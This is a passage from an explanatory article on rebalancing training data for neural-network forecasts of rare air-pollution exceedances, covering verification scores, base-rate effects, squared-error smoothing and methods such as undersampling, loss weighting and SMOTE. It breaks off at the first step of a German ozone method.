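# Rebalancing training data for neural forecasts of rare events: more detections, more false alarms

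## What is a rare-event forecast, and how are hits and false alarms counted?

A rare-event forecast predicts whether something uncommon will happen, such as a tornado, fog at an airport, or a day when ozone in city air exceeds a legal limit. Some of these forecasts come from neural networks, which are adjustable formulas that a computer fits to past records. Ordinary records contain few rare events, so networks fitted to them tend to miss such events. A common remedy is rebalancing, which gives the rare cases more influence in training than their real frequency would. Rebalanced networks usually catch more of the events but also raise more false alarms. Judging whether they are better overall requires counting both, and different ways of counting can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts.

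### Limits, exceedances and base rates

The European Environment Agency (EEA) explains that ozone forms near the ground when heat and light drive reactions between nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, so which days have high ozone depends largely on the weather. An exceedance occurs when the forecast quantity rises above a fixed value, called the exceedance limit.

Ozone has several limits. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881 on ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe* (2024) sets the level for informing the public at an hourly average of 180 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and the level for an alert at 240. For longer exposure, its target is that the day's highest eight-hour average should exceed 120 µg/m³ on no more than 25 days a year (18 from 2030), averaged over three years. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an eight-hour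 limit of 70 parts per billion (about 140 µg/m³), which it compares with the fourth-highest day of each year, averaged over three years. A single day above 120 µg/m³ or 70 parts per billion therefore need not breach the standard, but it is still an exceedance, which is the event to forecast.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. It depends on the limit, the place and the season. According to preliminary EEA data for 2025, 22.4% of reporting stations had more than 25 days above 120 µg/m³, so the base rate at each of them was at least 7% over the year. Hours above 180 µg/m³ can be much rarer. In *A real time model to forecast 24 hours ahead, ozone peaks*, Dutot, Rynkiewicz and colleagues (2008) studied spring and summer days in the French city of Orléans from 1999 to 2003, and only about 2% of those days exceeded 180 µg/m³. The rate was about 0.8% in the four years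 used for training (5 exceedances in 613 days) and about 6.7% in the summer of 2003, which was used for testing (7 in 105).

### What a neural forecaster is

The standard type is the feed-forward network, which *Prediction of Air Pollutants Concentration Based on an Extreme Learning Machine* (Zhang and Ding, 2017) describes for air pollution in Hong Kong. Its inputs are numbers that describe the situation, such as today's ozone and tomorrow's predicted temperature and wind. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, shifts the sum by a constant and passes it through a curved function. The last layer turns the outcome into a forecast. Without the curved functions, the network would reduce to ordinary linear regression. Such a network can be tiny; the one for Orléans had eight inputs and a single unit between input and output.

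Training means finding good weights. The computer runs the network on past cases and measures how far each output lies from what really happened. The measure of error is the loss, and for concentrations it is usually the squared error, averaged over all N training cases:

loss = (1/N) × sum of (forecast − observation)²

An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats until the loss is acceptably small. Because the loss is an average with one term per day, the exceedances supplied 5 of the 613 terms in the Orléans training years.

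A network can output either a concentration or a probability, and Dutot and colleagues built both kinds. Their first network forecast the next day's peak ozone in µg/m³. For the second, they replaced the final step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and trained the network on zeros and ones instead of concentrations. They read its output as the probability that ozone would pass 180 µg/m³. A forecast of 170 µg/m³ is not enough to work out that probability, which also depends on how widely the real values scatter around the forecast.

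To turn either kind of output into a warning, the forecaster chooses a warning threshold, the forecast value at which a warning goes out. Ideally, the forecaster does this by weighing the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alarm. The warning threshold is easy to confuse with the exceedance limit, which is fixed by law, especially because European law calls its limits "thresholds". In Orléans, the warning threshold for the probability network was 0.5. For the concentration network, the team added a margin for statistical uncertainty to each forecast and counted a warning if the total reached 180, so a forecast somewhat under 180 was enough.

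### The four outcomes

When forecasts are yes or no, each case falls into one of four categories. For example, over 1,000 days with a base rate of 2%, a forecaster might catch 80% of the exceedances and wrongly warn on 5% of the other days.

| | Exceedance | No exceedance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 hits | 49 false alarms | 65 |
| No warning | 4 misses | 931 correct negatives | 935 |
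| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About three in four of the warnings (49 of 65) are false, even though both percentages look good. This is because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 980 days, while the 80% hit rate applies to only 20.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are right, is nearly useless here. This forecaster is right on 947 of the 1,000 days, or 94.7%. A forecaster that never warns is right on 980 days, or 98%, but misses every exceedance.

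Meteorologists have known since 1884 that the percentage of correct forecasts can be misleading when an event is rare. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, discusses the tornado forecasts of Sergeant John Finley, who reported that 96.6% of them were correct. A critic named Gilbert pointed out in 1884 that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's 2,803 forecasts included 51 cases with tornadoes. He correctly forecast 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms, which was much more useful than always forecasting "no tornado", even though a smaller percentage of his forecasts were correct.

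Better scores either leave out the correct negatives or keep them in a separate column. Finley's base rate was 1.8%, close to that of the 1,000-day example, so comparing the two sets of forecasts is fair.

| Score | Definition | 1,000 days | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ all events | 80% | 55% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all non-events | 5% | 2.6% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ all warnings | 75% | 72% |
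| Precision | hits ÷ all warnings | 25% | 28% |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Frequency bias | all warnings ÷ all events | 3.25 | 1.96 |
| Success index | hit rate − false alarm rate | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The hit rate is also called recall, sensitivity or probability of detection, and the critical success index is also called the threat score. The success index is also called the Hanssen-Kuipers score, the Peirce skill score or the true skill statistic. A frequency bias above 1 means that there were more warnings than events.

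The two forecasters score equally on the critical success index, but the first scores far higher on the success index. Experts disagree about whether the success index suits rare events. Dutot and colleagues recommend it because large numbers of easy correct negatives do not inflate it. The World Meteorological Organization's working group on verification (JWGFVR) warns in its reference page, *Forecast verification*, that the score gives too much weight to the hit rate when events are rare and may suit common events better.

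The 1,000-day example supports the working group's warning. One more hit adds five points to the hit rate, and it takes 49 more false alarms to cancel that gain. A forecaster with 17 hits and 97 false alarms would therefore score slightly higher on the success index than the one in the table, despite having nearly twice as many false alarms. Its critical success index would be lower, at 0.15 instead of 0.23. That index also has problems, because it weights misses and false alarms equally and tends to drop as events get rarer. Users sometimes need heavy over-warning, too. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a miss are so serious that deliberate overforecasting may be justified.

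### Two quantities called "FAR"

The abbreviation "FAR" can stand for the false alarm rate, which is 5% in the 1,000-day example, or the false alarm ratio, which is 75%. Dutot and colleagues use it for the rate. JWGFVR and the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) use it for the ratio, though JMA (2023) adds that the denominator is sometimes the total number of cases, which gives a third quantity.

Spelling out the term does not always show which measure is meant. *False alarms and close calls*, an article on American tornado warnings, gave a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003, but this figure was the false alarm ratio, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. The same team later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), which included a survey of American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007. Of 26 articles that used the terms,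 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. An American government page, *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), uses "Hit Rate" to mean overall accuracy, which gives the forecaster that never warns a hit rate of 98%.

The only safe way to tell what a paper means by FAR is to check the formula or, better, the raw counts. The Orléans probability network caught 6 of the 7 exceedances in the summer of 2003 and raised 6 false alarms. The paper gives its FAR as 8%, although 6 false alarms in 98 ordinary days is about 6%, so the printed figures do not quite match. The false alarm ratio was 50%, because 6 of the 12 alarms were false. With so few events, all these figures are uncertain. Catching one more or one fewer exceedance would change the hit rate by 14 percentage points.

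### Why precision depends on the base rate

The hit rate looks only at days with an event and the false alarm rate only at days without one. Precision mixes the two groups, so it changes with their proportions. Stephenson gives the link, which is Bayes' theorem. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and π for the base rate,

precision = Hπ ÷ [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a warning is right equal H/F times the odds of the event, π/(1 − π). In the example, H/F is 16 and the odds of the event are 1 to 49, so the odds that a warning is right are 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%.

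Now suppose someone tests the same forecaster on 500 exceedances and 500 ordinary days. It scores 400 hits and 25 false alarms, so its precision is 94%. Precision measured on a test set that is half events is therefore a very poor guide to how often warnings will be right in real use, unless one converts it to the real base rate.

Real base rates also vary. With the same H and F, precision would be 12% at the Orléans training years' rate of 5 in 613 and 53% at the rate of summer 2003. This assumes that H and F stay constant, which is only roughly true. A summer with many exceedances probably also has many days that fall just short of the limit, and those days are the most likely to cause false alarms.

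The formula also shows how low the false alarm rate must be when events are rare. With a base rate of 2% and a hit rate of 80%, the false alarm rate must fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half of all warnings to come true.

### Calibration and the ROC curve

All the scores so far measure performance at a single warning threshold. Probability forecasts can also be judged without choosing a threshold, in two separate ways.

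Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast should be exceedances. To check this, one sorts the forecasts into bins by probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the forecast probability. Points below the diagonal mean that the forecast probabilities are too high. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecast of 2% every day is perfectly calibrated if the base rate is 2%, yet it does not distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

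The ROC curve (relative, or receiver, operating characteristic) measures that other ability. To draw it, one lowers the warning threshold step by step and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each step. Lowering the threshold can only add warnings, so the curve climbs to the right, from no warnings to a warning every day. The forecaster in the example is one point on such a curve, at a false alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 80%. The area under the curve is a common summary. It is 0.5 for a forecaster without skill, whose curve is a diagonal line, and 1 for a perfect forecaster.

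The ROC curve depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. Halving every probability leaves the ranking and the curve unchanged, but it makes a calibrated forecast badly miscalibrated. JWGFVR therefore treats the curve as a measure of potential usefulness, since a forecaster with a good curve and poor calibration may need only a correction to its probabilities. The curve also doesn't show the base rate. The point at 5% and 80% can describe a forecaster whose warnings are right a quarter of the time at a base rate of 2%, or one whose warnings are nearly always right on a test set that is half events.

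## Why does a network trained on ordinary data miss the extreme cases?

A network can miss exceedances for four reasons. It may forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which usually lies below the exceedance limit. It may correctly estimate the probability of an exceedance, but that probability may be too low to trigger a warning. Its training data may contain too few events to learn from. Its inputs may also lack the information that separates dangerous days from safe ones. Rebalancing can make a network issue more warnings, but it cannot supply missing events or information.

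### Squared error leads to forecasts of the average

Suppose that, given everything the forecaster knows today, tomorrow's peak ozone is normally distributed with a mean of 160 µg/m³ and a standard deviation of 15. The exceedance limit of 180 is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of an exceedance is about 9%. A network trained well on squared error will forecast 160 and give no warning. Ozone will exceed the limit on about 9 of every 100 such days, and the network will miss all of them.

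By the standard used in training, 160 is the best possible forecast. If m is the mean of the values that could follow from a given set of inputs, s is their standard deviation and c is the forecast, then

expected squared error = s² + (c − m)²

The choice of c does not affect s², so the expected squared error is smallest when c equals m, the conditional mean. Raising the forecast from 160 to 181 to trigger a warning would increase this error from 225 to 666.

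Because each forecast is an average, forecasts vary less than real values. Suppose daily peak ozone has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 30, and each forecast leaves an uncertainty of 15, as above. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(30² − 15²), or about 26. If everything follows a normal distribution, ozone exceeds 180 on about 98 days in 10,000, but the forecast exceeds 180 on only about 35. Of these, 24 are hits and 11 are false alarms. The hit rate is therefore about 24%, although no other forecast from the same inputs would have a lower squared error.

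On a map, the same averaging blurs the forecast. Suppose a smoke plume is equally likely to reach either of two towns, and will raise the concentration there to 200 while the other town stays at 60. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 130 for both towns, so the map shows no peak even though one town is certain to reach 200.

In *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling*, Abeysinghe, Munir and colleagues (2025) blame squared error and similar losses for forecasts that are too smooth and too low at the extremes. Their model, SynCast, forecasts particulate matter (fine particles in the air) over the Middle East and North Africa, using a basic network and a second stage that sharpens the result. In a dust storm in May 2022, the basic network underestimated the peaks and smoothed out the plume.

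The underestimate is much smaller by SynCast's overall measure, which compares the highest forecast values with the highest reference values. For the basic network, it ranged from −0.0023 to −0.0029, an underestimate of 0.2% to 0.3% if these are fractions. This measure can look good even when the peaks are in the wrong places. The basic network also learned from logarithms of the concentrations, and its loss grows more slowly than squared error when errors are large, so SynCast is not a clean test of squared error. Taking logarithms can itself lower the forecast. In the two-town example, averaging the logarithms gives about 110 instead of 130.

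In *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale*, Kheder, Boy and Liu (2026) reach the same diagnosis and offer a better comparison. Their model, Foehn, generates an ensemble of plausible maps instead of one average map. Over Europe, they compared its core network with five others that they trained on squared error with the same inputs. Foehn's forecasts were closer to the measurements and sharper at the peaks. The networks also differed in design, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

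Averaging Foehn's maps brings back some of the blur, even though the individual maps are sharp. Kheder and colleagues report that the average can miss the peak of an episode several days ahead. For two days of haze in Beijing in January 2022, the forecasts made one day earlier were 140 and 159 µg/m³, close to the measured 142 and 144. Five days ahead, the ensemble underestimated the peak. This fits the averaging explanation, because uncertainty grows with time and pulls the average further from the extremes.

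Forecasts can be blurred even when no training is involved. The Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS) calculates its global forecasts from physical and chemical equations on a grid of about 40 km, and Kheder and colleagues found almost no detail in them at scales below about 80 km.

The evidence for ozone is more limited. *AirMPA* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of ozone episodes in which Aurora, a large network for weather and air pollution, underestimated extreme ozone over southern China and central North America. The paper's own model also underestimated some extremes, despite a final training stage aimed at high concentrations. That model's main loss resembles the absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median rather than the mean. Pollution data usually have many low values and a long tail of high ones, so the median tends to be even lower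 than the mean.

AIFS-COMPO, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), only partly fits the pattern. Harder, Flemming and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-COMPO*, trained it on squared error and found its small-scale features slightly smoother than the physical model's. They attribute this to both the loss and the coarser training data, but they made the comparison on a map of how strongly airborne particles dim sunlight, not for ozone. For the same quantity, the network's five-day forecast reproduced a strong peak over North America in summer 2024, while the physical model's was clearly worse. The paper reports average errors, biases and correlations, which do not show how many exceedances the network would detect. ECMWF (2026) likewise emphasised average error, speed and the longer range of ten days when it introduced the system in October.

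### A warning threshold of 0.5 is too high for most rare events

A network that outputs probabilities can avoid the problem of averages, at least in principle. The usual loss for such networks is cross-entropy. If an event has a true probability p and the network forecasts q, then

expected loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals p, so a well-trained network gives the day in the ozone example its correct 9%. But a forecaster who warns only when the probability is above 0.5, a common default, still issues no warning. If the distribution is symmetric, the probability of passing 180 rises above 0.5 only when the mean rises above 180, so the probability network would issue exactly the same warnings as the concentration network.

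Calibrated forecasts of a rare event cannot often exceed 0.5. Their average must equal the base rate, so at a base rate of 2%, no more than 4% of them can be 0.5 or higher. The real share is usually much smaller. Here is a made-up set of perfectly calibrated forecasts for 1,000 days:

| Forecast probability | Days | Exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 |
| about 0.6% | 950 | 6 |

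With a warning threshold of 0.5, the forecaster issues 10 warnings and catches 6 of the 20 exceedances, a hit rate of 30%. With a threshold of 0.15, it issues 50 warnings, of which 14 are hits and 36 are false alarms. The higher threshold gives fewer wrong forecasts in total (18 instead of 42), so it would be the better choice if a miss and a false alarm did equal harm, but for most warning systems they do not.

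Still, a threshold of 0.5 isn't always too high. The Orléans probability network used it and caught most of the exceedances in the summer of 2003, when they were unusually common.

Results from Trondheim, Norway, are less encouraging. Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting*, tested six types of network at four monitoring stations. The networks were trained on 2019 data and forecast the next 24 hours throughout January 2020. The event was particulate pollution above the lowest class of a European index, with limits of 15 µg/m³ for PM2.5 (particles under 2.5 micrometres across) and 25 µg/m³ for PM10 (under 10 micrometres).

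The team measured the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A perfect score is 0. The Bayesian network, which learns a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single value, generally had the best probability scores:

| Station | Particles | Brier score | Hit rate | Precision |
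|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakke kirke | PM2.5 | 0.04 | 44% | 100% |
| Bakke kirke | PM10 | 0.03 | 30% | 100% |
| E6-Tiller | PM2.5 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| E6-Tiller | PM10 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
| Elgeseter | PM2.5 | 0.03 | 42% | 88% |
| Elgeseter | PM10 | 0.03 | 19% | 55% |
| Torvet | PM2.5 | 0.03 | 46% | 75% |
| Torvet | PM10 | 0.03 | 23% | 50% |

The other five types did only somewhat better at catching events. Across all 48 combinations of network, station and particle size, the hit rate was below 50% in 41 and zero in 7, while the Brier scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.08.

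When events are rare, a good Brier score is easy to get, because a forecast of 0% for every hour has a Brier score equal to the base rate. If events occurred in 3% of hours, a forecaster that never warned would score 0.03. The paper gives no event counts, so it is hard to tell how much of each of those low scores came from skill and how much from rarity.

At Bakke kirke, every warning from the Bayesian network was right, but it missed more than half of the events, as would be expected if its warning threshold were too high. Another type of network caught 64% of the PM2.5 events there, but only 66% of its warnings were right. Murad and colleagues also show this trade-off within a single network, where lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

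E6-Tiller looks different because none of the six types caught any of the PM2.5 events there or more than 12% of the PM10 events. The threshold may have contributed, but the data is the more likely problem, since every type failed at this station.

Training directly on exceedances had an advantage over forecasting concentrations. Performance fell when Murad and colleagues converted the Bayesian network's concentration forecasts into exceedance forecasts.

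### A low count of events is different from a low proportion

The Orléans networks had only 5 exceedances in their 613 training days. A record of 613,000 days from many stations, with 5,000 exceedances, would have the same proportion of exceedances but many more examples to learn from. As a rule of thumb, the relative uncertainty of a rate estimated from n independent events is about 1/√n, which is 45% for 5 events and 1.4% for 5,000.

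This is only the uncertainty in the overall rate. A network must also learn how the risk changes with temperature, wind and other conditions. The Orléans network had eight inputs, so it had more weights than exceedances in its training data. Many different sets of weights can fit five events about equally well but give different forecasts for the next hot day.

A low proportion of extreme cases does not by itself make a network miss them. Cross-entropy is smallest at the correct probability whether that probability is 50% or 0.5%, so a flexible enough network with plenty of events can learn rare ones properly. A training set with five exceedances and five ordinary days is balanced but too small to be much use. Having few events can also cause false alarms instead of misses. If all five exceedances happened to come with an east wind, the network might predict another whenever the wind blew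 from the east.

The effective count can be lower still, because events cluster. Five exceedances in one heatwave contain less information than five in different summers. A pollution episode that lasts 20 hours adds 20 events to an hourly record but only one weather situation. The Trondheim networks were trained on one year of data, so they probably learned from fewer separate episodes than the number of event hours suggests.

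Murad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data about some conditions, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter that remains in the observations themselves. Having few events creates epistemic uncertainty. In the ozone example, the standard deviation of 15 is aleatoric, and 100 more years of the same records would not remove it.

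One way to get more events is to define the event more broadly. Air pollution in Trondheim was usually in the lowest of the index's five classes and rarely went above the middle one, so Murad and colleagues combined the top four classes into one event. This gave the networks more cases to learn from, but a warning from them means only that pollution will rise above the lowest class, not that it will be dangerous.

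### The inputs may lack the necessary information

If 100 days all have the same inputs and the 9% risk from the ozone example, an ordinary network gives the same output for all of them, however it was trained. The forecaster can therefore warn on all 100 days, with 9 hits and 91 false alarms, or on none, with 9 misses. Doing better requires a new input, such as a more detailed wind forecast, that differs between the 9 event days and the other 91.

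Sometimes the information needed to predict an extreme event does not exist yet when the forecast is made. Two large forest fires started in south-western France on 12 July 2022. The forecast that Kheder and colleagues produced from data up to the 11th gave almost no chance that smoke would push PM2.5 above 25 µg/m³ near the fires on the 18th. Their forecast from the 13th, which included the fires, gave a chance of about one in three at a nearby bird reserve. Satellite-based estimates show that PM2.5 at the reserve did pass 25 µg/m³ on the 18th. Even on the 13th, the model had no information about whether the fires would grow or die down.

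In other cases the information exists but the network does not receive it. AIFS-COMPO has no direct input for emissions, although Harder and colleagues call them a main driver of changes in the air and suggest adding them. In Foehn, emissions data reduced the error of probability forecasts two to seven days ahead by 6% to 8%, averaged over all regions. But across most of Africa, the data made the average forecast about 4% worse, because global inventories misrepresent or omit many of the sources there.

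Abeysinghe and colleagues tested SynCast with and without surface weather inputs. In a version that kept most of an existing weather network unchanged, removing these inputs raised the typical PM2.5 error from 5.7 to 9.5 µg/m³. In a version that retrained the whole network, removing them made almost no difference (14.0 against 14.1), but that version was already much less accurate. The large effect in the first version may partly reflect the existing network's dependence on those inputs. These are average errors, so they don't directly measure how many extremes each version missed.

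A coarse grid can entirely hide places where pollution exceeds a threshold. Kheder and colleagues estimate that on an average day in 2022, 186 million people breathed air with more than 37.5 µg/m³ of PM2.5 while the average for their 40 km grid cell was below that level. Around Cairo on 2 January 2022, 16.6 million people breathed air above 75 µg/m³, but all of them lived in cells with averages below that level, so even a perfect forecast of the cell averages would have missed their exposure.

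The training data can also be wrong. Foehn learned from estimates that were on average 5.9 µg/m³ too low at Indian monitoring stations, and its own forecasts there were 10.9 µg/m³ too low. Giving more weight to the highest values in such data would not correct them.

### What rebalancing can change

Rebalancing can raise forecasts that are too low to trigger a warning, but how much rebalancing is needed depends on what the network forecasts. On the day in the ozone example, the odds of an exceedance are about 1 to 10. Counting exceedances ten times as much as other days in training makes those odds roughly even, which raises a probability network's output from 9% to about 50%, the threshold for a warning.

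The same change raises a concentration forecast only from 160 to about 172 µg/m³, still below the limit of 180. The forecast would reach 180 only if exceedances counted about 32 times as much as other days. The weight must be this large because the exceedances in the example average 187, only 7 above the limit, while the other days average 157, which is 23 below it. In both cases the higher forecast applies to every day with the same inputs, including the 91 in 100 without an exceedance.

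Repeating the five Orléans exceedances 100 times would produce 500 training examples, but still only five weather situations. Beyond raising a network's forecasts, the repetition might help it learn if it is too small to fit every case well. Ordinary days then have most of the influence on its weights, and giving exceedances more influence could lead it to represent dangerous conditions more accurately, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary days. The size of any such benefit has to be measured in experiments, including the German and Texas ozone studies covered later.

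## How is a training set rebalanced?

A forecaster who wants exceedances to count ten times as much in training can discard ordinary days, repeat the exceedances, draw them more often, multiply their errors or create artificial exceedances. Each method raises the ratio of exceedances to ordinary days in training by a factor k, called the rebalancing factor. The examples below use a set of 1,000 days with 20 exceedances, a ratio of 1 to 49, so k = 49 gives exceedances and ordinary days equal influence.

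### Discarding, repeating and weighting days

Random undersampling keeps all the exceedances and a random selection of the other days. For a fully balanced set, the forecaster keeps 20 of the 980 ordinary days, which leaves only 40 days to train on. Keeping 98 ordinary days gives k = 10.

Dutot and colleagues tried a milder version in Orléans, which they credit to Nunnari and colleagues (2004) and call pattern balancing. The number of ordinary days to keep is r(θ) times the number of exceedances, where θ is the exceedance limit and

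r(θ) = a·exp(bθ), with a = 1 and b = 0.0125

At a limit of 180 µg/m³, r is about 9.5. The forecaster would keep 190 ordinary days in the 1,000-day example, and k would be about 5. In Orléans, where the training data had only 5 exceedances, the rule cut the set from 613 days to about 50, and k was about 13. Dutot and colleagues also trained a network with twice as many ordinary days. The figure of 9.5 is poorly supported, because Dutot and colleagues give these values of a and b for limits between 0 and 100 but applied them at 180. At 100, the top of that range, r is only 3.5.

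Repetition is the simplest form of oversampling. With 49 copies of each exceedance, the training set has 980 exceedances and 980 ordinary days. No data is discarded, but training takes about twice as long.

Weighted sampling gets a similar result without storing copies. Networks usually learn from small random batches, adjusting their weights after each one. An ordinary batch of 50 days contains one exceedance on average, and 36% of batches contain none. If each exceedance is 49 times as likely to be drawn as each ordinary day, about 25 of the 50 will be exceedances. Over 1,000 draws, about 60% of the ordinary days are never drawn, but later draws include different ones, so training eventually uses them all.

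Sampling can also rebalance the data only partly. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied language models and translation systems trained on far more text in some languages than in others. They drew from each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature. In the 1,000-day example, this gives k = 49^(1 − 1/τ), which is 1 at τ = 1, 7 at τ = 2 and about 22 at τ = 5. As τ increases further, k approaches 49.

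Loss weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the error on each exceedance by k. *On the Value of Oversampling for Deep Learning in Software Defect Prediction* (2020) lists the practical advantages of weighting over repetition: it needs no extra memory, it saves computing time, and the weight is easy to change.

| Method | Exceedances | Ordinary days | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 20 | 980 | 1 |
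| Undersampling to equal numbers | 20 | 20 | 49 |
| Pattern balancing at 180 µg/m³ | 20 | 190 | 5 |
| Repetition | 980 (20 different) | 980 | 49 |
| Weighted sampling, per 1,000 draws | 500 (20 different) | 500 (about 390 different) | 49 |
| Loss weight of 49 | 20 | 980 | 49 |

### Balancing the whole range of concentrations

All these methods treat a day at 179 µg/m³ like a day at 60. For a network that forecasts concentrations, it may make more sense to balance the whole range. Histogram equalisation divides the range into intervals and repeats days until every interval has the same number of cases. Suppose the 1,000 days look like this:

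| Peak ozone (µg/m³) | Days | Average copies of each day | Cases after equalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 300 | 1.3 | 400 |
| 60 to 100 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 100 to 140 | 220 | 1.8 | 400 |
| 140 to 180 | 60 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Above 180 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

Exceedances now make up 400 of 2,000 cases, so k is about 12. The network also trains more on days between 140 and 180, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The result depends heavily on the choice of intervals. If four of the exceedances were above 220 and had their own interval, each would appear 100 times.

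Forecasters can also choose a separate loss weight for each interval by trial and error. *A data-driven approach to the forecasting of ground-level ozone concentration* (2020) describes such a search, with three weights, for stations in southern Switzerland. In one set of forecasts, the weights that worked best for the top three ozone classes together were 14, 8 and 2, while those that worked best for the top two were 12, 20 and 1. The best weights therefore depend on which days matter most to the forecaster.

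Density-based weighting uses a smooth curve instead of intervals. The forecaster fits a curve p(y) to how common each concentration y is, then weights each day in proportion to 1/p(y). If days near 90 µg/m³ are 50 times as common as days near 190, each day near 190 counts 50 times as much as a day near 90. Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi (2026), in *DADIR*, review several such methods, including DenseWeight, which bases its loss weights on a curve of this kind. The weights can become very large at the top of the range, where p(y) is close to zero and is estimated from very few days.

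### SMOTE: new cases between old ones

SMOTE creates exceedances that never happened. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, set out the original procedure from 2002. For a chosen exceedance with inputs x₁, the computer finds the five most similar exceedances, picks one of them at random (x₂) and draws a random number λ between 0 and 1. The new case is

x_new = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁)

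For example, with λ = 0.25, an exceedance with a temperature of 34 °C and a wind of 1 m/s and another with 30 °C and 3 m/s produce an artificial exceedance with 33 °C and 1.5 m/s. Similarity here means straight-line distance, so the forecaster should first put the inputs on a common scale. Otherwise, a variable with large values, such as air pressure, can dominate the choice of neighbours.

Adding four artificial cases per exceedance would raise the number of exceedances in the example from 20 to 100. Fully balancing the training set would take 48 per exceedance, but the original procedure combined SMOTE with undersampling, so it needed fewer artificial cases.

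Brown-Steiner, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of High-ozone Events Using GAM, SMOTE, and Tail Dependence Approaches*, used the same combination for ozone in Texas. Their model was a generalized additive model, a regression that adds up a curve for each input, not a neural network. In El Paso, with a limit that about a tenth of the cases exceeded, SMOTE raised the number of high-ozone training cases from 1,076 to 3,228, and undersampling cut the other cases from 9,662 to the same number. With a limit of 70 parts per billion, the high cases rose from 357 to 1,071 and the others fell from 10,381 to 1,071. Both versions had two artificial cases for every real one, but k was about 9 in the first and 29 in the second because undersampling removed a larger share of the other cases in the second.

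Intharah and colleagues review theoretical studies showing that SMOTE's artificial points do not, in general, follow the distribution of the real cases. Brown-Steiner and colleagues argue instead that the points are essentially new draws from that distribution. The artificial points always lie between existing ones, so SMOTE cannot produce a day hotter than the hottest exceedance on record. They also vary less than the real cases. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated, the variance of the new points would be only two thirds of the original, since the average of (1 − λ)² + λ² is 2/3. The variance shrinks less when neighbours are close, but with many inputs even the nearest neighbour may be far away.

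SMOTE's effect also depends on the number of exceedances. When there are many, the five nearest neighbours are so close that SMOTE almost copies the originals. With 20, they are far apart, and a point between two exceedances may fall among weather conditions that normally bring little ozone. Intharah and colleagues describe a direct check, which is to hide some of the ordinary cases, run SMOTE on the rest, and count how many artificial events are closest to a hidden ordinary case. Of the 71 experimental studies they examined, only 6 inspected the resampled data directly.

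### Artificial cases for concentration forecasts

A network that forecasts concentrations needs an ozone value for each artificial day, not just the label "exceedance". SMOTER, an adaptation of SMOTE, interpolates the concentration as well as the inputs. The user supplies a relevance function, which scores the importance of each concentration, and a cut-off score above which a day counts as rare. As a precaution for isolated cases, SMOGN interpolates only if the chosen neighbour is close, and otherwise adds a little random noise to the original case.

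DADIR, the method of Shahbazi and colleagues, replaces the cut-off with a more elaborate procedure in three phases:

1. The computer divides the range of target values at the point where cases are sparsest, then divides the parts in the same way. It stops dividing a part that has fewer than N/(log N)² cases, which is 21 for a set of 1,000.
2. A network called a conditional variational autoencoder learns to turn each case into a code of 16 numbers and to reconstruct the inputs from it. Errors on rare cases count more, in proportion to 1/p(y).
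3. Within each part of the range, the computer groups similar codes and adds artificial codes, starting with the smallest groups, until every part is as large as the largest. It interpolates the target value of each new code between two neighbours. The forecasting model then trains on the codes.

The method may not suit ozone. If concentrations have a single smooth peak, the sparsest point is at one end of the range, so DADIR's rule produces no division and there is nothing to balance. Any division would depend on small gaps among the highest values. The encoder also takes the target value as an input, so a forecast would need a way to encode days whose ozone is still unknown. Shahbazi and colleagues say the code should be much shorter than the list of inputs, but 13 of their 16 test datasets have fewer than 16 inputs. None of the datasets is about air pollution.

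### The German method

Deng, Manders and colleagues (2024), in *Ozone exceedance forecasting with enhanced extreme instance augmentation*, developed a different approach with data from 57 German stations for 1999 to 2018. Their event was a daily eight-hour maximum above 120 µg/m³. They used random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, but the procedure could also work with a neural network. It has seven steps:

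1. Split the data into a training set of N days and a test set.
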